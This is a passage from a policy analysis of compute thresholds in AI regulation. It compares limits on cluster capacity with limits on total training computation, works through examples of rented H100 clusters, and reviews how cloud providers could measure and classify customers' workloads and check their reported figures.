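The invoices would also look the same if the company had trained three unrelated models. The largest would then have used 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the company would have no duties for models with systemic risk. It would also have none if it had used the machines to run a finished model for customers or to forecast the weather. This makes sense for laws about dangerous models, but it means a government would learn little about how most rented chips are used, even with perfect compliance.

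### Is a crude measure good enough?

Many of these problems matter less if a threshold is only a first filter, as Heim and Koessler recommend. A simple, approximate measure is then acceptable, provided that crossing the threshold triggers only fairly light requirements, such as notifying the government or testing the model. Heim and Koessler add that most AI rules, including those on discrimination and privacy, should not depend on computation.

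They compare the filter with other laws that start with a simple number. For example, the US Environmental Protection Agency begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a certain level. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their risks, although smaller platforms could cause harm too.

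According to Heim and Koessler, a 2024 critique of compute thresholds by the AI researcher Sara Hooker doubts that training computation is a good measure of risk and warns that thresholds may quickly become obsolete. Both points have some merit. Heim and Koessler report that the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold each year. At that rate the largest runs grow tenfold in about 20 months, so a threshold set to catch only the most advanced models would soon include many that were no longer close to the frontier. As algorithms improve, a dangerous model could also eventually be trained with less computation than the threshold.

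Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker pays too little attention to what thresholds are for. They know of no better measure that is available before training begins. A benchmark score comes later, and a developer may be able to lower it without making the model much less capable. Heim and Koessler expect the link between computation and capability to weaken gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust the threshold or add other measures.

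The reply is convincing for a duty to notify but weaker for the EU's other duties, because a developer whose model crosses 10²⁵ FLOP must also reduce risks and secure the model before anyone has established that it is dangerous. This problem is less serious because developers can contest the presumption, and the Commission's power to designate smaller models helps it catch dangerous models below the threshold. The definitions in the state laws have neither safeguard. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks, and that it might then need to pass another law.

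## When do counts of machines and counts of computation give different answers?

Whether a limit on capacity and a limit on total computation agree about a job depends on how long the job lasts. A cluster with a peak rate of C operations per second and a utilisation of U performs U × C operations each second. The number of seconds it needs to reach a total of F operations is therefore

T = F ÷ (U × C).

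This break-even time is the 29 days calculated earlier for the two limits in the revoked US executive order, 10²⁰ FLOP/s and 10²⁶ FLOP, at 40% utilisation. A cluster exactly at the capacity limit that stops after a week has reached that limit but not the computation limit.

A cluster with x times the capacity limit that runs a job for y times the break-even time performs x × y times the limit on total computation. A capacity rule depends only on x, while a training rule depends on x × y, so the two rules give different results for large clusters that run briefly and small clusters that run for a long time.

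Break-even times vary widely between the rules described so far. At 40% utilisation they are:

| Capacity limit | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ FLOP/s (revoked US order) | 2.9 days | 29 days |
| 12 million TPP, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s at 16-bit (US remote-access rule) | 386 days | 10.6 years |

The longer the break-even time, the stricter the capacity limit is compared with the limit on total computation. For the draft treaty's limits of 16 H100s and 10²² FLOP, the break-even time is 18 days.

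*The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) uses the same relation to estimate how many chips Brazil or Mexico would need to train a national model in 90 or 150 days. For the same total computation, training over 150 days requires 40% fewer chips than training over 90.

The break-even time depends heavily on utilisation. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites 38% to 43% for Meta's Llama 3.1 on H100s, which would put the order's break-even time between 27 and 30 days. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports only 21% for the main training stage of a much smaller model, which would make it 55 days. The figures in *Thomson* (2026) imply about 65%, or 18 days, but that utilisation is unusually high and relies partly on measurements from a smaller model. If the developers had assumed a flat 30%, their estimate of total computation would have been less than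 half as large.

Two chips with the same peak rate can have different utilisation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists 989 trillion operations per second for both the H100 and the H200, but the H200 can read its memory 43% faster. A job that often waits for memory will finish sooner on H200s, although the two chips are equal in a capacity count.

### Short jobs on large clusters, long jobs on small ones

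The following examples use H100s at their dense 16-bit peak and assume 40% utilisation.

Suppose a customer rents 202,000 chips for one day. The cluster peaks at 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, twice the order's capacity limit, but performs 6.9 × 10²⁴ operations, or 7% of 10²⁶. It would need another 11 hours to reach the European threshold of 10²⁵.

Another customer rents about 50,500 chips, half the capacity limit at 16-bit precision, and trains one model for 58 days. The training run reaches 10²⁶ FLOP, but the cluster never reaches the capacity limit. At 8-bit precision, the same chips would be right at the limit.

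Two customers can do the same amount of computation and fall on opposite sides of the remote-access threshold. A Chinese company that rents 757 H100s abroad for a year uses 6.6 million chip-hours and performs about 9.4 × 10²⁴ operations, but stays just under the threshold of 12 million TPP. A second company that rents 7,570 H100s for 36.5 days uses the same number of chip-hours and performs the same number of operations, but has access to about 120 million TPP, ten times the threshold.

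The first company is also close to the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. If its utilisation were 43% instead of 40%, it could train a model above that threshold in that year without exceeding the US threshold. The US threshold would therefore delay such a model but not prevent it.

### Reused chips

Successive rentals can also add up to more than a training threshold when each one falls below it. Suppose a developer trains one model on 30,000 H100s for 30 days with each of four providers in turn, saving a checkpoint before each move. Each rental contributes 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations, and the total is 1.2 × 10²⁶, above the American training threshold.

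The developer's capacity at any moment is 3.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, less than a third of the order's limit. If a regulator added up all the chips the developer had used, it would get 120,000 chips with a combined capacity of 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, which is over the limit, although no cluster of that size ever existed.

Suppose a provider has 120,000 H100s and rents all of them to ten customers in turn, for three days each. If every customer registers its cluster, the register contains ten clusters with 1.2 million chips in total, ten times as many as the provider has.

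Over the month, the pool also performs 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, because ten three-day rentals of 120,000 chips each total the same 86.4 million chip-hours as the developer's four rentals. But each of the ten customers performs 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. If each trains one model, all ten models are over the European threshold but far below the American one.

Regulators can add up operations or chip-hours across customers without double counting, because each happens only once. They can add up capacities only if the customers had them at the same time, since otherwise they may count the same machines more than once.

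Shared pools of this kind are common in science. The French supercomputer Jean Zay has a section with 1,456 H100s. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) says this section can supply up to 12.75 million chip-hours a year. Training the Lucie model took about three months and used 574,564 chip-hours, so the section could serve 22 projects of that size in a year. If each project registered the whole section as its cluster, the register would show about 32,000 chips.

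### A documented training run

Apertus is a language model that Swiss universities and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released in September 2025. According to *Apertus* (2025), training the largest version took 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 6 million chip-hours, on 4,096 of NVIDIA's GH200 chips. The GH200 has about the same peak speed for dense 16-bit arithmetic as an H100, so utilisation was about 32%, or lower if the chip-hours are an underestimate.

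*An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) says the run lasted roughly three months. If all 4,096 chips had worked for 90 days, they would have used 8.8 million chip-hours, nearly 50% more than the published figure. A provider that knew only how many chips it had assigned, and assumed 40% utilisation, would estimate 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is almost twice the developers' figure and would wrongly place the model over the European threshold.

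The developers later continued training the model. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that the project was allocated 9 million chip-hours but logged only about 2 million for its main training stages. The logged figure leaves out later fine-tuning, evaluation, experiments and idle time. The main stage of further training for the largest model used 1.5 million of the logged hours. At the original run's utilisation, those hours would add about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP and bring the model's total, excluding fine-tuning, to 8.4 × 10²⁴, still below the European threshold.

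Smaller projects can have a similar gap. *It's All Training* (2026) describes a synthetic training data project that used 16,044 H100-hours. Only 6,145 of them went into producing the final data, and the rest went into development.

The table shows how four limits would apply to these jobs. The TPP column assumes that the remote-access rule covers the customer, though it would not for Apertus.

| Job | Peak capacity | Operations | Over 10²⁰ FLOP/s? | Over 12 million TPP? | Over 10²⁵ FLOP? | Over 10²⁶ FLOP? |
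|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 202,000 H100s for one day | 2.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 6.9 × 10²⁴ | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 50,500 H100s for 58 days | 5.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 757 H100s for a year | 7.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 9.4 × 10²⁴ | No | No | No | No |
| 7,570 H100s for 36.5 days | 7.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 9.4 × 10²⁴ | No | Yes | No | No |
| One model on 30,000 H100s from each of four providers in turn | 3.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
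| One of ten customers renting a pool of 120,000 H100s in turn | 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Apertus, developers' figure | 4.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | No | Yes | No | No |
| Apertus, assuming 4,096 chips for 90 days at 40% | 4.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | No | Yes | Yes | No |

### When capacity is the better measure

A regulator can know a cluster's capacity before any work starts, but the total computation used in a training run is partly a forecast until the run ends. This matters more as clusters get faster. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that the largest AI data centres can perform about 3 × 10²⁰ operations per second, after allowing for utilisation. At that speed, a developer would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about nine hours and 10²⁶ in less than four days. A regulator that heard about the run only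 when it crossed the threshold would have very little time to respond.

Speed can also matter in itself. Training that takes a year on 757 chips takes about five weeks on 7,570, so a company with the larger number can start on its next model sooner. It can also serve about ten times as many users at once, or run ten times as many copies of a finished model. An annual total of computation would not distinguish ten copies that ran all year from a hundred that ran for a tenth of it. A government worried about a sudden large cyberattack, for example, would probably find the number of copies that can run at once more useful.

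A capacity limit can also restrict total computation indirectly, because developers do not want to spend many years training one model. If no training run lasts more than 90 days, reaching 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% utilisation takes at least 3.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, or about 32,500 H100s. A capacity limit at that level would catch every such run on a single cluster. The order's limit was about three times higher, so it could miss some of these runs, but a lower limit would also catch more clusters that never train a large model.

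A developer also cannot always make up for a lack of time by adding chips. The more chips work on one job, the more data has to move between and within them each second. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that, for runs of up to three months, training with more than 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 200 times the American threshold, would be inefficient with present technology because moving the data would take longer than the arithmetic. A run that has to finish in a day would meet this problem at a much smaller total, so 202,000 chips might not reach 40% utilisation.

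### Training across several sites

Capacity rules that specify a location or a minimum network speed are based on the assumption that a large training job needs one fast network, but this is becoming less certain. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes two alternatives: large companies could divide a job among several of their own data centres, or many smaller participants could train a model together over the internet.

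Google has tested the first approach. In its method, several groups of chips each train their own copy of the model and combine their progress as they go, without waiting for one another at every step. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over connections of 2 to 5 Gbit/s. Those speeds are far below the ones in the executive order and BIS's proposal, and below even the draft treaty's 25 Gbit/s.

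The resulting models seem to be about as good as conventionally trained ones. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), Google compares the two methods on models of up to 9 billion parameters and finds similar results on standard tests. However, Google ran these experiments itself, and the models are far smaller than the most advanced ones.

One of the experiments closely resembles renting extra chips on demand. Google trained a small model on four groups of chips that were always available, and let up to 12 more groups join and leave during training. Every version used the same total computation. With all 12 extra groups, training took 38% less time than with none, and the model scored about the same. Peak capacity was four times as high, but both versions would count the same under a rule based on total computation.

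In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) tried the second approach with participants who could join or leave at any time. They trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections, using roughly 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. The model performed about as well as Meta's older Llama 2 70B, which was trained on nearly twice as many tokens, though the researchers caution that the comparison is not fully controlled.

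At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run, but never more than 20 in the same round. Lidin and colleagues expected each to have at least eight B200s. If each had exactly eight, 20 participants would have a total of 5.8 million TPP, below the remote-access threshold, and 70 would have 20 million, above it. That threshold would not apply to unconnected volunteers, but the example shows that whether a total exceeds it can depend on whether a regulator counts machines at one time or over the whole run.

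Some of the machines' work also never reached the model. On average, about 24 participants submitted updates in each round, and the system used updates from only 17 of them. A count of busy chips would include the rejected work, which contributed nothing to the model's capabilities.

These results weaken any rule that treats each site as a separate cluster. Suppose a company has 40,000 H100s at each of four sites connected by slow links. No site reaches the order's capacity limit, but at 40% utilisation the four together would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 18 days. The draft treaty would still count them as one cluster, and the remote-access rule might treat them as linked data centres.

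Rules based on total computation do not have this problem, and they may be stricter for training across sites. Epoch AI cites research on an earlier version of Google's method, in which going from one group of machines to eight worsened the model as much as using a third less computation. A developer would need more operations to produce an equally capable model, and so would cross the threshold sooner. Google's newer results suggest that this disadvantage is smaller for larger models.

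Models trained over the internet still use relatively little computation. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest of them had used 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thousandth of what the largest models overall had used. The computation used in these projects had grown about 20-fold each year, compared with fivefold for the most advanced models, but Epoch AI did not expect them to catch up this decade. It thought the main obstacle would be getting enough chips, rather than slow connections.

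Large companies already have the chips and could divide a job among their own sites much sooner. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* works through an example that uses 10 gigawatts across a dozen sites. Epoch AI expects developers to build individual sites of several gigawatts first, each of which would probably exceed 10²⁰ FLOP/s on its own.

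## What can a cloud provider measure about a customer's computation?

Under most of these rules, developers count their own computation, and they have a stake in the result. A cloud provider could check their figures, since it knows which machines each customer had and for how long. *Governing Through the Cloud* proposes that providers keep records on their largest customers, compare those records with what the customers report, and help enforce the rules by restricting access. But providers normally promise not to look at a customer's code or data, so they have to infer what the machines are doing without seeing either.

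### From the invoice to the chip

A provider can measure computation at several levels, from the number of chips a customer has to the calculations on each chip. If a company rents 5,000 H100s for two weeks and its utilisation is 40%, it performs 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations.

The provider already knows how many chips are available to a customer, because it assigned them. Customers can hardly falsify the number, and it reveals little about them except the scale of their plans. But it gives only an upper limit on the computation performed. At their peak rate, the 5,000 chips could perform 6.0 × 10²⁴ operations in two weeks, two and a half times as many as they actually performed, and the chip count would be the same if they had been idle.

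Chip-hours are already on the invoice, and they account for changes in the number of chips during the rental. If a customer gives back half its chips one week into a two-week rental, its chip-hours fall by a quarter. To convert chip-hours into operations, the provider still has to guess the utilisation, which can vary threefold between jobs. Chip-hours are also commercially sensitive, because a competitor that saw them could tell how much the customer is spending and when its big projects start.

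Some providers also record how busy each chip is, to keep their service running well. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, took nine readings a second from NVIDIA chips, including power, temperature and memory use, without measurably slowing the work. However, the standard "utilisation" reading on these chips is the share of time in which the chip is running any program, not the share of its peak rate that it reaches. If the company's chips were busy 90% of the time, a provider that multiplied the peak rate by 90% would get 5.4 × 10²⁴ operations, a worse estimate than one based on the invoice and a guess of 40%.

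Other readings can improve the estimate. Memory traffic and power use both give some idea of how much arithmetic a chip is doing. Power use does not rise in proportion to the work, though, and the provider would have to calibrate it for each type of chip. These readings reveal more about the customer, such as how efficiently it uses its chips. Traffic between machines can also indicate how the customer has divided its model among them.

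The most direct method is to record operations on the chip itself, using its built-in instruction counters. Reading these in detail can slow a job greatly. Rahman and Tajdari describe another team's method, based on an NVIDIA debugging tool, that added 1,200% to 5,300% to the running time, so a one-hour job would take between 13 and 54 hours. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that chips could have meters for clock cycles or some other sign of activity. Counting clock cycles alone would have the same weakness as the utilisation reading, because a chip can spend many cycles waiting for data.

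Even a perfect count of a customer's operations gives only an upper limit on the compute used for any one model, because some of the operations may not have contributed to that model. Very detailed measurements also carry the greatest risk to confidentiality. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) cites studies in which researchers recovered a model's design and weights from a chip's physical signals.

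The type of rental also affects what a provider can measure. If it rents out virtual machines, its own software runs underneath the customer's and can take readings. On "bare metal" machines, the customer runs all the software. The provider still controls the network and the power supply, but it may not be able to read the chips' counters.

### Accounting and classification

*Governing Through the Cloud* distinguishes between compute accounting, which estimates how much computation a customer used, and workload classification, which identifies what kind of work it was. A company that rents a cluster for a fortnight would receive the same invoice whether it trained one model, trained five, or answered questions from users of a finished model. Classification could separate training from answering questions and, combined with records of which machines worked on which job, could show how much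 computation went into each model.

The simplest evidence is the customer's order. A customer that wants tens of thousands of AI chips on one fast network probably intends to train something large. The network settings can also limit how large a single job could be. If a provider divides a customer's 5,000 chips equally among five separate InfiniBand partitions, no job that depends on that network can use more than 1,000 of them. With on-demand clusters, the provider would have to save these settings before releasing the machines.

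More precise methods use patterns in how the machines behave. In a large training run, the chips tend to work at a fairly constant rate, exchange data with each other in a regular pattern and send little to the internet. *Governing Through the Cloud* reports, from interviews with six commercial providers in late 2023 and early 2024, that providers often already collect this kind of data to improve their services.

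One proposal is that customers with enough chips to train an advanced model should declare what they are doing with them. The provider would then run an automatic classifier on data from the machines and investigate if the result was uncertain or contradicted the declaration.

### Tests of classification

*Governing Through the Cloud* cites a 2022 study in which classifiers distinguished AI jobs across ten model designs with 95% accuracy, using a dataset of more than 3,000 jobs from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It warns that such studies covered few types of hardware and that researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, so real customers' work would be more varied. A 5% error rate may also be too high if a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to the government.

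Rahman and Tajdari tested a wider range of hardware in 2026. They recorded 1,404 runs of 162 jobs on nine NVIDIA chip models, from a laptop chip to the B200, and trained a classifier to tell training from other work. It was right 98.2% of the time and wrongly labelled about 3% of the other work as training. When they trained it on eight of the chip models and tested it on the ninth, it was at least 99% accurate.

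The largest machines in this test had eight chips, and all the runs together used about 117 chip-hours. The company in the example uses that much in less than two minutes. The method also works only if the readings have not been falsified. A cloud provider can probably trust them when it controls the software that the customer's programs run on, but a regulator has less reason to trust readings from a company that operates its own machines.

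Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200 chip instead of using the chip's own readings. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier sorted these into training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen before. Training stood out mainly because of the optimiser update, when the chip changes the model's weights in each training step. This update mostly moves data through memory, so it looks different from the heavy arithmetic before it.

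Gargiulo and Kulp made sure that every recording of training contained at least one complete update. In a large job with longer updates, a five-second recording might not contain one. They also tested only one chip, so it is not yet known whether the method works on other hardware.

A power meter for a whole building would be easier to install than a probe on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method for detecting training from a building's power use. Chips in a large training job alternate between calculating and exchanging results, typically about once a second, so the building's power rises and falls in a regular rhythm, though the rhythm may drift over time. The method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, and needed only two meter readings a second.

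These results come entirely from simulations in which one job accounted for 90% of the data centre's peak AI power. The method might work less well in a cloud data centre with many customers of similar size. It also detects the rhythm rather than training itself, so other work with a similar cycle can trigger it.

Even a low error rate produces many false alarms when there is a lot to check. If 1% of five-minute checks gave a false alarm, a data centre that never trained a large model would trigger about three a day, although Kimpson and colleagues can reduce this by combining a whole day's data. At Rahman and Tajdari's 3%, a provider that checked 10,000 non-training jobs would flag about 300. It makes more sense to classify only the few jobs large enough to matter. All three 2026 studies also tested disguised training and found that some forms were harder to detect.

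A more basic difficulty is that training and inference may become harder to tell apart. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that this could happen as the two grow more alike. The legal definitions already count some inference. California includes reinforcement learning and the European Commission includes generating private synthetic data, both of which involve a good deal of inference. A provider that classified every chip-hour correctly but added up only the training could therefore get a total that was too low.

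### Know-your-customer checks

Billing data may be good enough to decide which customers a provider should look at more closely. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed a system modelled on the checks banks make to prevent money laundering. Providers would convert each customer's chip-hours into operations and apply the checks to anyone who reached a set total. Egan and Heim suggested starting at about the amount of compute used to train models such as GPT-4.

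The provider would then have to identify the company, its directors and the people who ultimately own or control it. It would also have to ask in general terms what the computing was for, keep records, and report customers that matched a government description of high risk. These checks would apply to every customer above the threshold, while those that BIS expects under the remote-access rule are meant to find companies from particular countries.

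When a provider does not know in advance how much a customer will use, Egan and Heim recommend warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold. If the customer reached the threshold without completing the checks, the provider would cut off the customer's access. Performing 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation, so for a threshold at that level the warnings would come at about 35 million and 56 million H100-hours.

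The second warning may leave little time. A customer with 100,000 H100s would go from 80% to 100% of the threshold in less than six days, or in 14 hours if the threshold were 10²⁵. Egan and Heim reply that customers on this scale usually negotiate with a sales team first, so the provider can begin the checks before the work starts. They also expect most customers to be either far below the threshold or well above it. That seems reasonable for 10²⁶, but less so for 10²⁵, which a customer could in principle reach with machines booked through a website.

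A running total also grows when a customer is not training a model. If a company ran a chatbot on 1,000 H100s, a provider that assumed 40% utilisation would calculate that the company had passed 10²⁵ operations in about ten months. Egan and Heim designed their scheme for model development and left inference for later work, but they acknowledge that a provider cannot always tell the two apart. Mistaking inference for development means some paperwork for the customer if the total triggers an identity check, but it would be more serious if the total triggered the legal duties for advanced models.

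### Development costs more than the final run

A customer's total can overstate a model's training compute even when all of it goes into developing that model. Egan and Heim say in a footnote that a developer's total use "could be two to four times the actual training compute", because developers try many versions before the final training run. They give no source, but two projects described earlier are roughly in line with this estimate. One synthetic-data project used 2.6 times as many chip-hours as its final dataset required. The project behind Apertus 1.5 was allocated 4.5 times as many hours as it logged for its main training stages, though it may not have used them all.

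If the estimate is right, a bill corresponds to a much smaller final run:

| Operations estimated from the bill | Final run, if development doubles the total | Final run, if development quadruples the total |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁵ (50% warning) | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 10²⁶ (threshold) | 5 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁵ |
| 4 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |

A customer who has just been billed for 10²⁶ operations has therefore probably not used more than half of them to train a single model. The provider could wait until the bill reached 4 × 10²⁶ before questioning the customer, but by then a developer that needed fewer experiments might have trained a model with twice the threshold. A low limit makes sense for deciding which customers to question, as long as nobody treats the bill as proof that a model has crossed the threshold.

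Uncertainty about utilisation widens the range further. A customer billed for 70 million H100-hours could have performed between 5 × 10²⁵ and 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations. Excluding development work, the final run could have used between 1.3 × 10²⁵ and 7.5 × 10²⁵, a sixfold range. The legal total may be higher than the final run because some development work also counts.

On-demand clusters could make it easier to estimate the compute used in a final training run. If a developer rents small clusters for experiments and a large one for the final run, the provider has a separate record of each, and the largest is a better guide to the final run than the combined total. The provider has only that total when the developer does everything on one long reservation, unless it also classifies the work.

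### The Commerce Department's proposal of January 2024

The US government came close to requiring some of this. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring US cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report transactions with them that "could result" in the training of a large AI model with capabilities useful for malicious cyber activity. The identity checks came from an order President Trump signed in January 2021 to stop foreign hackers from using American cloud services, and the reports on AI training from President Biden's order of October 2023.

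BSA (2024), a trade association for software companies including Microsoft, Oracle and IBM, described the reporting duty in its comments on the proposal. A provider's first report would include the customer's name, address, means of payment and internet addresses. It would also include the estimated number of operations, the training's start and end dates, and information about the customer's training methods and cybersecurity. The department could then ask for more. Criminal penalties went up to a fine of $1 million and 20 years in prison.

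A provider can calculate whether a transaction "could" result in a large model if the definition sets a numerical compute threshold. For example, five thousand H100s cannot perform 10²⁶ operations in two weeks, so that rental would fall below a threshold of 10²⁶. But the proposed definition of a large model referred to "technical parameters of concern" and to conditions that the department would set later. It also depended on whether the model could help with activities such as deception or misinformation, which a provider cannot determine from chip-hours.

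BSA asked for a threshold based on computation instead, such as the order's 10²⁶ operations. It acknowledged that this would include customers running other large jobs, because providers cannot tell why a customer needs so much computing power, and that it would miss small but powerful models.

BSA also objected that providers often lack the information they would have to report. For instance, they generally do not know whether someone has gained unauthorised access to a customer's model weights. This is convincing, and *Governing Through the Cloud* similarly concludes that providers do not normally collect details of a customer's code, data or training settings. The objection is weaker for the number of operations, which a provider can estimate at least roughly from its bills.

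The legal objection was that the reports appeared to violate the Stored Communications Act. This US law generally prohibits providers from giving the government information about their customers without a subpoena, court order or warrant, depending on the type of information. BSA suggested that foreign customers report to the government themselves and that providers only check that they had done so. That would avoid much of the conflict, but the government would again depend on the customer's own figures unless someone compared them with the provider's records.

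The identity checks would also have been a large task because, as BSA pointed out, a provider would have to check all its customers to find out which were foreign. BSA warned that some customers might move to foreign competitors that had no such duty. It asked the department to deal with the two presidential orders in separate rules. That distinction became more important in January 2025, when Trump revoked Biden's order, which removed the basis for the AI reports but not the separate basis for the identity checks. It is uncertain whether the department has since withdrawn the proposal, issued a final rule or left it pending.

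### What providers cannot see

If a developer uses several providers, none of them can measure the developer's total compute, even with excellent records. *Governing Through the Cloud* argues that this problem is limited because few companies can supply enough chips for the largest models, and proposes that providers share information. Egan and Heim warn that US competition law may restrict such sharing, but point to techniques that let two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. A customer with several accounts at one provider should be easier to identify, because providers probably already look for such customers when they enforce their terms of service.

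Resellers add another company between the provider and the user. The 2024 proposal would have required US providers to ensure that their foreign resellers checked customers' identities. BSA objected that providers cannot see into a reseller's systems. A provider can still count the chip-hours it sells to a reseller, but it may not know whether they went to one customer or to hundreds.

Managed services cause a similar problem. The customer pays to use a software platform, and the company that runs the platform manages the machines. If that company rents the machines from a cloud provider, the provider's customer is the platform company, not the developer using the platform. BSA read the 2024 proposal as excluding such services and wanted the final rule to exclude them explicitly. But the platform company may know a good deal about each job, so this could leave out the company with the best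 records.

The largest gap concerns companies that own their machines. *Governing Through the Cloud* notes that the most advanced AI research takes place at the biggest cloud companies or in close partnership with them. When the developer is also the provider, there may be no invoice and no independent party to check the developer's figures. Egan and Heim suggest that such companies could monitor their own use under the same rules as cloud providers. *Governing Through the Cloud* adds that regulators may need inspections or whistleblower schemes. A power meter outside the company's control, like the one Kimpson and colleagues simulated, might eventually help show whether a site was training a large model, but a regulator would need other data to calculate how many operations the training took.

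## How could a rule count capacity that exists only for hours or days?

Cloud providers know how many chips each customer had and for how long, but much less about what the chips computed. A rule for short-lived clusters can use providers' records of chip allocation or do without them. Governments and researchers have at least outlined five designs: a register of owners' chips, a report of each customer's peak capacity, a running total of chip-hours, a check on large reservations, and a developer's report backed by the provider's records.

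To compare the five designs, suppose that each aims to catch anyone who trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in the American state laws. At 40% utilisation, this takes about 70 million H100-hours, or roughly 32,500 H100s running for 90 days. The designs that count capacity can use a limit of 32,500 H100s, and those that count chip-hours can use a limit of 70 million. These limits are illustrative and do not come from the proposals.

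### Five designs

The simplest design is a register in which the owner of the chips reports its installed capacity once, regardless of who uses it. The revoked US executive order imposed a similar duty. *Governing Through the Cloud* considers such reporting useful for identifying which companies matter, and suggests spot checks and a registry of chip sales to verify the reports. Short rentals don't affect the count because the chips stay in place when customers change, but this also means the register doesn't show who used them.

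Alternatively, the provider could report the largest capacity each customer had at any one time. The US remote-access rule counts something similar, but only to decide whether a supplier needs a licence. *Governing Through the Cloud* proposes that providers estimate customers' rates of computing as well as the total computing they use. A general duty to report every large customer's peak would go further than either. It would cover a cluster that exists for an hour, and would treat it the same as a cluster of equal size that lasts a year.

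A running total of usage takes time into account. Egan and Heim's proposed threshold for customer checks works this way, but they don't say when old usage stops counting. Without a cutoff, a company that kept 1,000 H100s would reach 70 million chip-hours after eight years. Adding a rolling window to their scheme, so that only the last 30 or 365 days count, would prevent this.

Under a reservation check, the provider has to question a customer before the work starts if the customer orders enough chips for long enough to reach the limit. Egan and Heim note that contracts often specify the total amount of compute in advance. *Governing Through the Cloud* outlines a process in which the provider first lists which of its hardware configurations could train an advanced model efficiently. The provider then checks the identity of any customer who requests one and finds out what the customer plans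 to do.

The last design leaves the count to the developer, as the European and American training laws do, and uses the provider's records to check it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that all three jurisdictions it examined rely on developers' own figures and have no independent technical way to verify them. *Governing Through the Cloud* proposes that providers check the figures.

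The developer's report would have to be detailed enough to check. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends itemised reports, which would let a provider compare each item with a rental. It also suggests that policymakers may want to regulate developers or "model families" instead of individual models. Regulating developers would suit providers, who keep records by customer, not by model, but a company could then reach the limit by training many small models.

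A provider would find it harder to confirm other parts of the same proposal. A developer would count the compute behind larger models used for distillation and exclude work done only to reduce risks to society. But the larger model may have run on another provider's machines years earlier, and on an invoice, safety work looks much like any other work.

### A rolling total, worked through

For a window of 30 or 365 days, the customer's total is

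R = Σ (wᵢ × hᵢ),

where hᵢ is the number of chip-hours of type i that the provider assigned to the customer within the window. The weight wᵢ is the peak rate of that chip divided by the peak rate of an H100, so the result is in H100-hours. At dense 16-bit precision, the weight is 1 for an H100, 0.32 for an A100 and 2.28 for a B200. At 40% utilisation, each H100-hour is worth about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

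The 30-day window needs a lower limit because a 90-day training run at a steady pace uses a third of its chip-hours in 30 days. So the limit here is 23.3 million H100-hours.

Suppose one customer rents four clusters from the same provider in a year:

| Rental | H100-hours | Highest 30-day total | 365-day total at the end of the rental |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s, 1–10 March | 24.0 million | 24.0 million | 24.0 million |
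| 20,000 H100s, 1–30 June | 14.4 million | 14.4 million | 38.4 million |
| 12,000 B200s, 1–30 September | 19.7 million | 19.7 million | 58.1 million |
| 20,000 H100s, 1–30 December | 14.4 million | 14.4 million | 72.5 million |

The 30-day total passes its limit on 10 March, when the customer has performed about 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations, a third of the target. This gives the provider an early warning to watch the customer, though it is a false alarm if the work was a physics simulation. The three later rentals never push the 30-day total over the limit, although the customer may be continuing to train the same model.

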